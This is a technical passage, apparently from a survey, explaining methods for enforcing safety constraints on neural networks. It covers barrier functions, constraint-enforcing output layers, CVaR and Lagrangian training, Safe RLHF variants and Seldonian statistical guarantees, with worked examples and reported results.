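∇h(x)ᵀ(F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Given the state x, the only unknown is u, and the condition is a linear rule on u, like the pump's limit on the total dose. The same output layers can therefore enforce it.

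The guarantee requires a correct model of the dynamics, F and G, in which the action enters linearly. If gusts of wind can push the robot by any amount, the rule can hold only with some probability. The robot must also start in the safe region, and every safe state must have an action that satisfies the condition within the limits of the motors and brakes. This last requirement can fail for a robot that controls its acceleration. If it moves at 5 m/s and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs 2.5 metres to stop. At 1 metre from the wall, a crash is certain even though h is still positive. h therefore has to depend on speed as well as distance.

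The condition must also hold at every moment, but computers issue commands in steps. With α = 10 per second, the condition allows the robot to move towards the wall at 10 m/s when it is 1 metre away. If the next command comes 0.2 seconds later, the robot will already have hit the wall, because at that speed it would cover 2 metres in that time.

### Violations, performance and running time

Min and Azizan compared HardNet with other methods on two tasks. The first was solving optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, and the second was steering a simulated wheeled robot around two obstacles. The conventional method for the first task was a numerical solver. For the second, it was a filter that changes a standard controller's action as little as needed to satisfy the barrier conditions. DC3 is an earlier method that corrects a network's output in a series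 of small steps. Lower objectives and costs are better, and the times cover a whole test run.

| Method | Optimisation: objective | Largest violation | Time | Obstacles: cost | Largest violation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | −14.28 | 0.0 | 1,182 ms | 948 | 0.0 | 579 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.3 ms | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms |
| Network with penalties | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.4 ms | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
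| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 9.6 ms | 481* | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0.0 | 6.7 ms | 519 | 0.0 | 2.7 ms |

The asterisk marks a cost of 480.21, rounded up to show that it is slightly above the 480.10 of the network with penalties.

On the optimisation problems, HardNet ran about 177 times as fast as the solver, with an objective value 1.3% worse. Training it took 17 times as long as training a plain network. In the obstacle task, HardNet's cost was 45% below the filter's and 8% above that of the network with penalties, which broke the barrier conditions. Those violations were not necessarily collisions, because the conditions require more than staying out of the obstacles.

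Hard rules can also improve accuracy where data are missing. In a curve-fitting task with training points from only the middle 60% of the range, HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network. When the data covered the whole range, HardNet's error was slightly higher than the plain network's, at 0.06 compared with 0.04.

Grontas and colleagues used the same kind of optimisation problem with up to 1,000 variables. They accepted a solution if it missed no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective was within 5% of a conventional solver's. Πnet met both limits on the vast majority of problems, while DC3 had unacceptably large errors on the larger ones. Πnet solved one large problem in 6 milliseconds, compared with about 10 seconds for the solver, and 1,024 of them in 0.28 seconds, compared with three hours. Its speed advantage depends on the problem, though.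 For a single convex problem with 100 variables, a conventional solver took 1.9 milliseconds and Πnet took 5.5 milliseconds.

The controller in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) can handle more rules than it has outputs. If the raw action breaks a rule, its output layer calculates candidate actions that lie exactly on one or more limits. It discards those that break any other rule and returns the remaining one closest to the raw action. A second network learns how cautious the barrier condition should be in each state, replacing the fixed α.

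In simulation, the controller steered a point past three obstacles, under limits on position and speed, without breaking any constraints. Its average cost over five training runs was 226, with a standard deviation of 95. A conventional filter had a cost of 379 with α = 10 and 1,095 with α = 0.1, a setting that made it too conservative to reach the goal. The new controller ran in 11.3 seconds, and the filter with α = 10 took 13.6. The violation rate was 2.7% for a plain network and 3.0% for HardNet. HardNet's failures do not contradict its theorem, because the task had too many rules for two outputs.

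### When the layer blocks learning

The layer can stop a network from learning. Suppose the pump's raw output is (3, 2), which the rule on the total turns into (1.5, 0.5), and the right doses are (1, 0). Both doses should fall equally to reduce the squared error. But lowering both raw doses slightly and equally doesn't change the final doses, because the layer then subtracts less. The gradient is exactly zero, although the right doses satisfy the rule and the network hasn't reached them.

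Min and Azizan show that this happens whenever the change that would reduce the loss is a combination of the directions that the layer has corrected. Training on many examples at once usually helps, since the other examples still change θ. In a small demonstration, either adding a second example or making the training steps ten times as large freed a stuck network. Developers can also train without the layer at first, penalizing rule violations, so that most raw outputs are already allowed when they switch the layer on.

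Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, change the layer itself. They choose an anchor point u₀ inside a convex allowed set and pull every raw output u towards it:

p(u) = u₀ + r(|u − u₀|²)·(q(u) − u₀).

Here q(u) is u if u is allowed, and otherwise the point where the line from u₀ to u leaves the set. The function r rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so different raw outputs always give different final outputs, and the layer never cancels a gradient completely.

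The drawback is that the network can approach the limit but never reach it. Suppose a single output is a dose with a limit of 2, an anchor at 0 and r(z) = (1 + z)/(2 + z). A raw output of 3 becomes 1.82, and 10 becomes 1.98. If the best dose is exactly 2, training keeps raising the raw output with less and less effect. At 10, raising it by 1 adds about 0.003 to the dose.

### A layer in training or a filter afterwards

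Developers can also train an ordinary network and add the same correction afterwards as a filter. The outputs obey the rule either way, but the network has not learned to account for the filter. In an example from Grontas and colleagues, the best unrestricted output is x + 2, while the best output that obeys y ≤ x is x − 2. A filter moves x + 2 to x, which obeys the rule but is not the best choice. A network trained with the layer can learn to return x − 2.

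They also measured the difference on problems with 100 variables. After about eight seconds of training, the network with a filter reached an objective on average 2.2% worse than the solver's, compared with 0.2% worse for the network with the layer. Further training reduced the gap to 0.07% with the layer but did not help the network with the filter. Zhao and colleagues show a similar effect in a simulated robot. The network trained with the layer went around the obstacles, while the one trained without it headed for a gap between them and got stuck because the filter intervened too late.

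Leino and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear advantage in training with their layer. This may be because the layer seldom changes the top class, so the network has few corrections to learn from. A filter is also easier to add to an existing network, and developers can change its rule without retraining.

### How a rule that always holds can still fail

The claim of zero failures holds only if an allowed output exists. Suppose one rule requires at least 1.5 units of insulin when glucose is high, and another permits at most 1 unit soon after a meal dose. When both apply, no dose is allowed. Leino and colleagues' layer returns no answer in such cases, so a backup has to take over.

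Chung and Kousik tested what happens when nobody has checked this assumption. They trained networks to mark which states and actions were safe, and used ShardNet to keep a controller within those limits. None of the simulated runs failed with two networks that had passed formal verification. With an unverified network, 20 of 3,000 runs broke a safety constraint and 5 reached a state with no allowed action, although each run lasted only ten steps. Zhao and colleagues also assume, without proof, that their combined barrier functions always leave an allowed action.

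Iterative layers can also stop too early. A simple scheme for the pump would repeatedly correct the total and then raise any negative dose to zero. Starting from (3, 0), it gives (2.5, 0), then (2.25, 0), and the excess halves each round. After ten rounds the total is still about 0.001 units too high. Πnet uses a better scheme, but after a finite number of rounds it too satisfies inequalities only approximately.

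If a layer places corrected outputs exactly on the limit, rounding can push them past it, even when the layer uses an exact formula. In common 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 2 is about 2.0000002. An error of that size is harmless in an insulin dose, but rounding errors can grow if two rows of A are nearly parallel, because A⁺ then contains very large numbers. Developers can allow for both rounding and early stopping by giving the layer a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.99 instead of 2.

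The barrier condition needs a larger margin when measurements can be wrong. If the robot's sensor overestimates its distance from the wall by half a metre, the condition lets it keep moving until it hits the wall. Treating the wall as half a metre closer than measured restores the guarantee, but only if the sensor's error never exceeds half a metre.

No margin helps with a hazard that the rule leaves out, such as a person standing between the robot and the wall.

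## Training under limits on failure probability and tail risk

An output layer can enforce only a rule that someone has written as a formula. Nobody has a formula for "gives no dangerous medical advice". For rules like this, and for rules that chance events can break, developers can instead put a limit on failures into the training problem itself:

minimise over θ the average task loss, subject to Pr[f(x) breaks the specification] ≤ ε.

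This requirement is a chance constraint. With ε = 0.001, the goal of training is to find the best-performing network that fails on at most one input in a thousand. Unlike a hard constraint, a chance constraint holds only if training finds a θ that satisfies it.

### Why training cannot simply count failures

Training adjusts θ according to how a small change in θ would affect the quantity being reduced. Suppose the maximum insulin dose is 2 units and the network returns 2.3. The failure indicator, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, equals 1. A slightly better θ might lower the dose to 2.29, but the indicator would still be 1. Its gradient is therefore zero and can't be used to improve θ.

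Training a language model can avoid this problem because the model samples its outputs. Training can reduce the probability of each sampled response that fails, which lowers p smoothly. But this works only on batches that contain a failure. If p is 10⁻⁴, 97% of batches of 256 responses contain none.

Developers therefore usually replace the failure probability with a quantity that also reflects how bad each output is. The simplest such quantity is the expected cost. Each output receives a cost C, and the average of C must stay at or below d. If costs are never negative and every failure has a cost of at least 1, then p ≤ d, because the failures alone add at least p to the average. If either condition does not hold, a limit on the average may not bound p at all.

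A second choice is a smooth surrogate for the indicator. For a dose y, one option is

max(0, 1 + (y − 2)/w).

This equals 1 at the limit, increases as the dose goes further over the limit, and falls to 0 at a distance w below it. It is never smaller than the indicator, so its average is an upper bound on p. With w = 0.1, a dose of 1.95 counts as half a failure and a dose of 2.3 counts as four failures. Both now have a gradient that pushes the dose down.

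### The average of the worst cases

The third substitute is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it as the expected cost given that the cost is at or above its 1 − α quantile, and uses it as a constraint of the form CVaR ≤ β. An equivalent formula is easier to optimise:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)]/α }.

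The best η is the cost that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. The second term is the average amount by which costs in that worst fraction exceed η.

A limit on CVaR also limits the failure probability. If CVaR_α(C) ≤ t, then Pr[C > t] ≤ α. Otherwise, the worst fraction α of cases would all have costs above t, so their average, CVaR_α(C), would also exceed t. If a failure is any cost above t, setting α = ε is enough to satisfy the chance constraint.

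CVaR is closely related to the smooth surrogate. Suppose C is the dose and t = 2. If the surrogate with width w averages at most α, then setting η = 2 − w in the formula shows that CVaR is at most 2. Optimising η therefore chooses the width automatically.

Two policies, or ways of choosing outputs, illustrate what CVaR adds to the mean. Policy A always has a loss of 0.01, while Policy B has a loss of 10 in one case in a thousand and zero otherwise.

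| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99th percentile of cost | 0.01 | 0 |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| CVaR over the worst 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

In the worst 1% of B's cases, one tenth have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the average is 1. The two policies have the same mean cost, so no limit on the mean can separate them, and a limit on the 99th percentile would favour B. A satisfies a limit of 0.02 on CVaR over the worst 1%, but B does not.

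CVaR can also be too strict. If a failure means a cost above 0.5, B fails in only 0.1% of cases and meets a chance constraint with ε = 1%. Its CVaR of 1 is still above 0.5, because CVaR depends on how severe failures are as well as how often they happen.

### Putting a price on violations

Developers still have to combine the limit with the network's ordinary task. The Lagrangian method does this by giving violations a price λ, called the multiplier. Let R(θ) be the average reward for doing the task well, and let J(θ) be the average cost minus its limit, so that the constraint holds when J ≤ 0. The method looks for

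max over θ of min over λ ≥ 0 of { R(θ) − λ·J(θ) }.

Training repeats four operations:

1. Run the current network on a batch of inputs and record the reward and cost of each output.
2. Move θ slightly in the direction that raises R − λJ.
3. Estimate J, often from a running average over recent batches.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + s·J), where s is a small step size.

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the average cost is above its limit and falls while the average is below it. The same steps work with the CVaR of the cost in place of its average.

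A model can violate the constraint during training, because the multiplier λ rises only after a violation, and it can also violate the constraint after training. Suppose a model takes a risky action with probability q, earns a reward of q and must keep q at or below 0.01. Its objective is q − λ(q − 0.01). If λ is below 1, the best q is 1, and if λ is above 1, the best q is 0. If training finds the best q at every step, one step with q = 1 raises λ by 0.99s, where s is the step size for λ, and about 99 steps with q = 0 then lower it by 0.01s each. Averaged over training, the model takes the risk 1% of the time, which meets the limit. But if training stops at a step where q = 1, the finished model takes the risk every time.

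Real training changes θ gradually, so the swings are smaller, but the underlying problem remains. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that Lagrangian methods guarantee only that the constraint holds on average over training, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is not practical.

Two theoretical papers on language models try to strengthen these guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two Lagrangian algorithms converge, whereas earlier approaches had only experimental support. An algorithm that converges can still violate the constraints during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this by proving that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs during training satisfies the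 constraints, including altered versions run only to collect feedback.

### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of the Lagrangian method in language models builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is trained to earn high rewards. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked workers to judge the two separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, which covered 14 categories of harm. A cost above zero means the response is harmful.

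Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Guaranteeing this for all possible responses was too difficult, so they limited the average cost instead. Their rule for the multiplier updates its logarithm, which keeps λ positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + s·λ·J.

In the first round, λ started at 1 and s was 0.01, so an average cost 5 points above the limit would raise λ to about 1.05 in one step.

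The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. After the first round, they also searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and added them to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that workers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo score for helpfulness, a rating based on pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points in human judgements, which corresponds to being preferred to the original model about 89% of the time.

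Adjusting the weight on the cost during training seems to have helped. Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and moderate weights still did worse than Safe RLHF.

The final model still gave a harmful response to about one in 41 evaluation prompts, and the constraint did not guarantee even that rate. In the last two rounds, it required the average learned cost to be at most −3. Because costs can be negative, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. For example, if 90% of responses have a cost of −10 and 10% have a cost of +20, the average is −7, which meets the limit although one response in ten is harmful.

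### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit and colleagues changed both the penalty and the cost model. Their objective is

maximise R(θ) − λ·max(0, J(θ)),

with λ fixed throughout training. The penalty applies only while the average cost is above its limit, and a model gains nothing by going further below it.

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, setting λ = R_max/ε keeps the constraint violation of the best solution to the penalised problem within ε. That solution must score at least as well as the best model that obeys the constraint, which incurs no penalty. Its reward can be at most R_max higher than that model's, so its penalty cannot exceed R_max, and its violation is at most R_max/λ = ε. Pandit and colleagues' theorem also allows rewards as low as −R_max, for which this argument would require λ to be twice as large.

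The theorem covers only an exact optimum, which training a large network is not guaranteed to reach. With rewards up to 10 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000, but Pandit and colleagues used a moderate value chosen by experiment. "Certifiable" therefore refers to the average cost of an ideal solution, and Pandit and colleagues state that their method does not enforce safety for each response.

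Their criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model is more important in practice. That model was trained partly on comparisons between responses. Even when both responses are harmless, the comparison raises the cost of the slightly less safe one. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "harmful", so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The cost model also reacted to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, one response said that this was unrealistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this response unsafe.

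The replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 prompts and responses, each labelled safe or unsafe. It returns a score between 0 and 1. Because the scores are never negative, a limit on their average does limit the probability of a high score. If the average is at most 0.05, at most 10% of responses can score above 0.5.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model's response was less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. It was more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503, so the extra safety did not visibly reduce helpfulness. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, it gave 14 unsafe responses, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. But responses in that test were scored by the same cost model that had guided training, which favours the new method.

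### Training on the tail

Both of these methods limit an average. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) instead trained on the worst cases. Their method, Risk-Averse RLHF, generates a batch of responses, ranks them by reward and updates the model using only the lowest-scoring fraction α. Starting with only the lowest-scoring responses would leave out good examples, so the method first uses whole batches and then gradually reduces the fraction it keeps.

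Chaudhary and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with six billion. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and two others were to continue sometimes toxic texts without toxicity. For the most negative openings of film reviews, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. GPT-J, in a single training run, scored −1.51 with ordinary RLHF and −1.11 with the risk-averse version. The risk-averse models also did better on both toxicity tasks.

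However, the text became slightly less natural. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns real text lower probability, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Reducing α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both GPT-2's reward and its perplexity.

These tails consist of difficult prompts. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead measured the tail made up of the worst responses to each prompt. They also trained one model that takes α as an input, so that users can choose how cautious it should be.

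Their training uses the formula with η, reversed because low rewards are the bad outcomes. A small second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each α. For α = 0.1, each sampled response with a reward above η raises η by one unit, and each one below lowers it by nine, so η settles where a tenth of the responses fall below it. The language model then learns to avoid responses below η, while a response far above η counts no more than one just above it.

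To measure the tail, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and averaged the lowest scores. The table shows results for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Higher scores are better. The safety score is the negative of a learned harm cost, and the review score is the predicted probability of a positive tone.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
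|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on almost the whole distribution, with α = 0.9, raised the average score for film reviews but left the worst fifth scoring lower than before training. Training on the worst tenth improved that fifth but gave a somewhat lower average. These review scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so only the larger differences are meaningful. On the safety task, the more cautious setting did better on both measures.

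The risk-conditioned model nearly matched separate models trained for each level of risk, and took only about 8% longer to train than one of them. Describing the desired level of caution in the prompt, without any training, gave a safety score of just 0.98 for the worst 20%.

The safety scores do not measure how much helpfulness was lost to caution, because the reward in that task was the negative of the harm cost. With the same training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.68 on the worst 20%, only slightly above the 8.54 scored by a model less than a hundredth of its size. A high score evidently does not require a capable model, and perhaps does not require a useful answer either.

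*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), measured both sides of the trade-off. The method sorts the costs of responses from the new model and from a reference model, then compares the two lists rank by rank. Developers choose each rank's weight, and if they put all the weight on the worst ranks, the method compares the two models' CVaR. The constraint adds up the improvements across ranks without subtracting the deteriorations, so it guarantees a lower CVaR only if no rank in the tail gets worse.

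On Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 97% of responses as safe after training with the CVaR weighting, 93% after Safe RLHF, and 55% before either. The CVaR weighting gave a better tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, which is the tradeoff CVaR is meant to make. The reward model also rated Safe RLHF's responses higher more often. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts absent from training, a separate language model rated the CVaR version less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

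### When the measured cost is low but failures remain

All these language-model methods optimise a learned score, but the true failure rate also includes harmful responses that score well. Training reduces the share of responses that are harmful and score badly, but it may increase the share that are harmful and score well by favouring whatever the cost model fails to detect. In Pandit and colleagues' check of 1,000 responses from their own model, the new cost model passed 898, and human experts judged 56 of those unsafe, so removing every flagged response would still have left 56 failures. Safe RLHF's cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly, and the workers who supplied its safety judgements agreed only about two thirds of the time.

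Small tails are also hard to sample. The worst 20% of 64 responses is 13, but the worst 1% is less than one. With the settings that Liu and colleagues report for Pythia, a full training run generates about 2.6 million responses, so a failure with a probability of one in a million would appear only two or three times. Similarly, Policy B's costly outcome never occurs in 37% of samples of 1,000 cases, and the estimated mean and CVaR are then both zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that ordinary sampling provides little training signal for rare undesirable outputs, and uses a learned sampler that produces them more often.

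CVaR does not solve the problem of rare prompts either. Liu and colleagues compute it separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. If the model always fails on one prompt in a thousand, that prompt gets only a thousandth of the weight, as it would in an ordinary mean. They also give no rule for choosing α, which they describe as a problem in every field that uses CVaR.

A constraint that holds on the training prompts may fail on new ones, because training chose θ to satisfy it on those particular prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test to Safe RLHF for this reason. Fresh prompts from the operating distribution can provide a bound on p, as in failure-free testing, but a bound on CVaR also requires a maximum possible cost. Suppose 10,000 fresh cases all have zero cost. At 95% confidence, the probability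 of failure could still be as high as 0.03%. If a failure has a cost of 10, CVaR over the worst 1% could then be as high as 0.3, and if the cost has no upper limit, neither does CVaR. Limiting the worst CVaR over several input distributions can allow for some changes in use.

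## Statistical guarantees for the parameters that training returns

Training against a limit on failures lowers the measured failure rate, but the finished network may still break the limit on new inputs. An algorithm can nevertheless promise that it will rarely return such a network, provided it may sometimes return no network at all. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms that keep this promise Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The promise has the form

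Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the network it returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when there is too much of it. If the failure probability p(θ) must not exceed ε, then g(θ) = p(θ) − ε.

Only D is random in this formula, so 1 − δ describes the algorithm and not any particular network. At most a fraction δ of runs on fresh data would return a network that exceeds the limit.

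### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the other

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms use 20% for choosing a network and 80% for testing it.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Run the candidate on the second part and compute an upper bound on g that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
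4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The held-out data is not used to choose the candidate, so the candidate's results on that data are a fair sample of its results on new inputs. A candidate tends to look safer than it is on the data used to choose it, so Step 2 doubles the usual margin of error when predicting the outcome of the test.

Returning no solution counts as safe, which makes sense if an existing system can stay in use. An algorithm that never returned a network would satisfy the guarantee, so developers have to judge usefulness separately. Even when δ = 5%, more than 5% of the returned networks can be unsafe. If training only produced networks slightly over the limit, about 5% of them would pass the test by chance, and every returned network would be unsafe.

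Thomas and colleagues tested the scheme by predicting the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to the project's website, UMass' *AI Safety*. The Seldonian versions kept it within 0.05 points, with roughly 95% confidence.

Another experiment adjusted the formula that sets a simulated diabetic patient's insulin dose before meals. A new formula was required not to cause more low blood sugar than the old one. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a formula that did so, and it could improve on the old formula after one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often broke the requirement, even though its training objective penalised low blood sugar.

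### Which bound to use when failures are rare

If a candidate passes 10,000 held-out tests without a failure, its failure probability p is at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If there are k failures, the exact upper bound is the largest p for which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least 5%. One failure in 10,000 tests raises the bound to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴.

Thomas and colleagues instead used two general methods for bounding an average. One of them, Hoeffding's inequality, works for any quantity between 0 and 1 and adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed average. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it gives p ≤ 1.2%, about forty times the exact bound.

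The other tool, Student's t-test, adds a multiple of s/√n to the average, where s is the standard deviation of the results. It usually gives tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality, but it assumes that the average follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation quasi-Seldonian, and point out that medical researchers use the same approximations. These approximations are a poor choice when failures are rare. If no test fails, s is zero and the t-test gives p ≤ 0, which 10,000 tests cannot show.

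### Several candidates and one test set

Developers who train 20 candidates and test them all on the same data have 20 chances of being misled. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. Testing each candidate at confidence 1 − δ/20 therefore keeps the chance of any error to at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and no failures in 10,000 tests, the upper bound on a candidate's failure probability becomes ln(20/0.05)/10,000, or about 6.0 × 10⁻⁴.

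| Failures in 10,000 tests | 1 candidate | 20 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 11.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 16.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The correction raises the bound only slightly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Leaving it out can void the guarantee. Suppose every network that a team trains has a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the team retrains until one passes 10,000 tests without a failure. Each network passes with a probability of 5%. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. The team would then report 95% confidence in a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, even though its procedure had a 64% chance of accepting a network right at that limit. Drawing new test data for each attempt doesn't help, because each attempt still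 gives another chance to pass by luck.

A team that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can test attempt k at confidence 1 − δ/(k(k + 1)). This keeps the probability that any bound is wrong to at most δ, however many attempts the team makes. The team would test the twentieth attempt at 99.988% confidence, and a test with no failures would give an upper bound of 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability.

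The correction also requires that the team learn nothing from a failed test except that it failed. The second candidate is then the network the team would train after one failure, so the list of candidates is independent of the test data. If the team trains on the failed inputs, later candidates depend on the test set. A network could memorise all 10,000 correct answers and still fail on every other input. Correcting for the number of candidates does not fix this, so the team also needs new test data.

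Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, try to reuse the test data safely. They train a classifier to recognise dangerous situations and estimate its error rates on data also used to train it. To compensate, they allow for errors in the classifier's scores, always in the direction that makes the risk look larger. The size of this allowance depends on the classifier's Lipschitz constant and on how densely the data cover the possible inputs.

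In a simulated control task, their system had 3 collisions in ten million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for a Lagrangian method that performed equally well. The guarantee is hard to extend to models with many inputs, because covering the input space densely then takes far more data, or to models with standard attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. The method also needs a default action that is known to be safe.

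### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian scheme to Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to be helpful while limiting its average harm cost. The new method is called High-Confidence Safe RLHF, or HC-RLHF. In the first step, it trains a candidate under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

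average cost + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit and

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√m.

B is the number of responses in a training batch and m is the number of held-out prompts. The factors t and t′ come from Student's t-test, and both are close to 1.3 for δ = 0.1. The researchers chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint during training, and the program estimates the average and standard deviation from recent responses.

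In the second step, the finished candidate answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The t-test turns these scores into an upper bound on the average cost. The algorithm returns the model if the bound is at most τ, and otherwise returns no solution. With 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 2% of a standard deviation above the observed average.

According to the theorem, the algorithm has a probability of at most δ of returning a model whose true average cost is above τ. It can return such a model only if the computed bound is at most τ. The bound is then below the true average and therefore false, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the average of the scores is normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality would remove this assumption if costs had known limits, but it would give a looser bound.

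The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They tested the guarantee on the smallest model, with δ = 0.1, τ = 0 and 1,000 training examples per run. None of the 30 runs returned an unsafe model, as judged on a large held-out data set. This result implies a failure rate of at most 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%, but the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe models.

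A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on LLaMA3.2-3B at five limits, with one training run for each. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met those of −9 and −12. The difference is probably due to the pessimistic constraint in HC-RLHF's first step, since Safe RLHF has no margin for error.

A separate language model, GPT-4o mini, compared answers from the two methods on 100 new prompts:

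| Model and question | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B, less harmful | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B, more helpful | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, less harmful | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, more helpful | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The gain in helpfulness is fairly clear, but with only 100 prompts, chance could explain much of the difference in harm.

The guarantee applies to the expected cost under a learned cost model, not the probability of a harmful answer, so Safe RLHF's problems with averages and undetected harm remain. The meaning of τ is also less certain than in Safe RLHF, where labels made zero the border between harmless and harmful answers. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between two answers. Adding the same number to every cost doesn't change these comparisons, so the training doesn't determine which answers have a cost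 of zero.

If people checked the candidate's answers to the same 4,000 prompts and found none harmful, they could conclude more directly that p ≤ 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, without any assumption about normal distributions or costs. The checking would take more work, and errors in it could still make the bound wrong.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Held-out testing sets aside data that could have improved the network. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds let developers use every example for both training and certification. In their usual form, these bounds apply to a network whose parameters θ are random. Developers choose a prior distribution P over θ before seeing the data. Training returns a posterior distribution Q, often a bell curve around a learned value for each parameter. For each new input, the system draws θ from Q and runs the network with those parameters.

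Let r̂ be the average error on n training examples of networks drawn from Q, and r their average failure probability on new inputs. With confidence 1 − δ,

kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

The left side measures how far the training error is from the true one:

kl(r̂ ‖ r) = r̂·ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂)·ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)).

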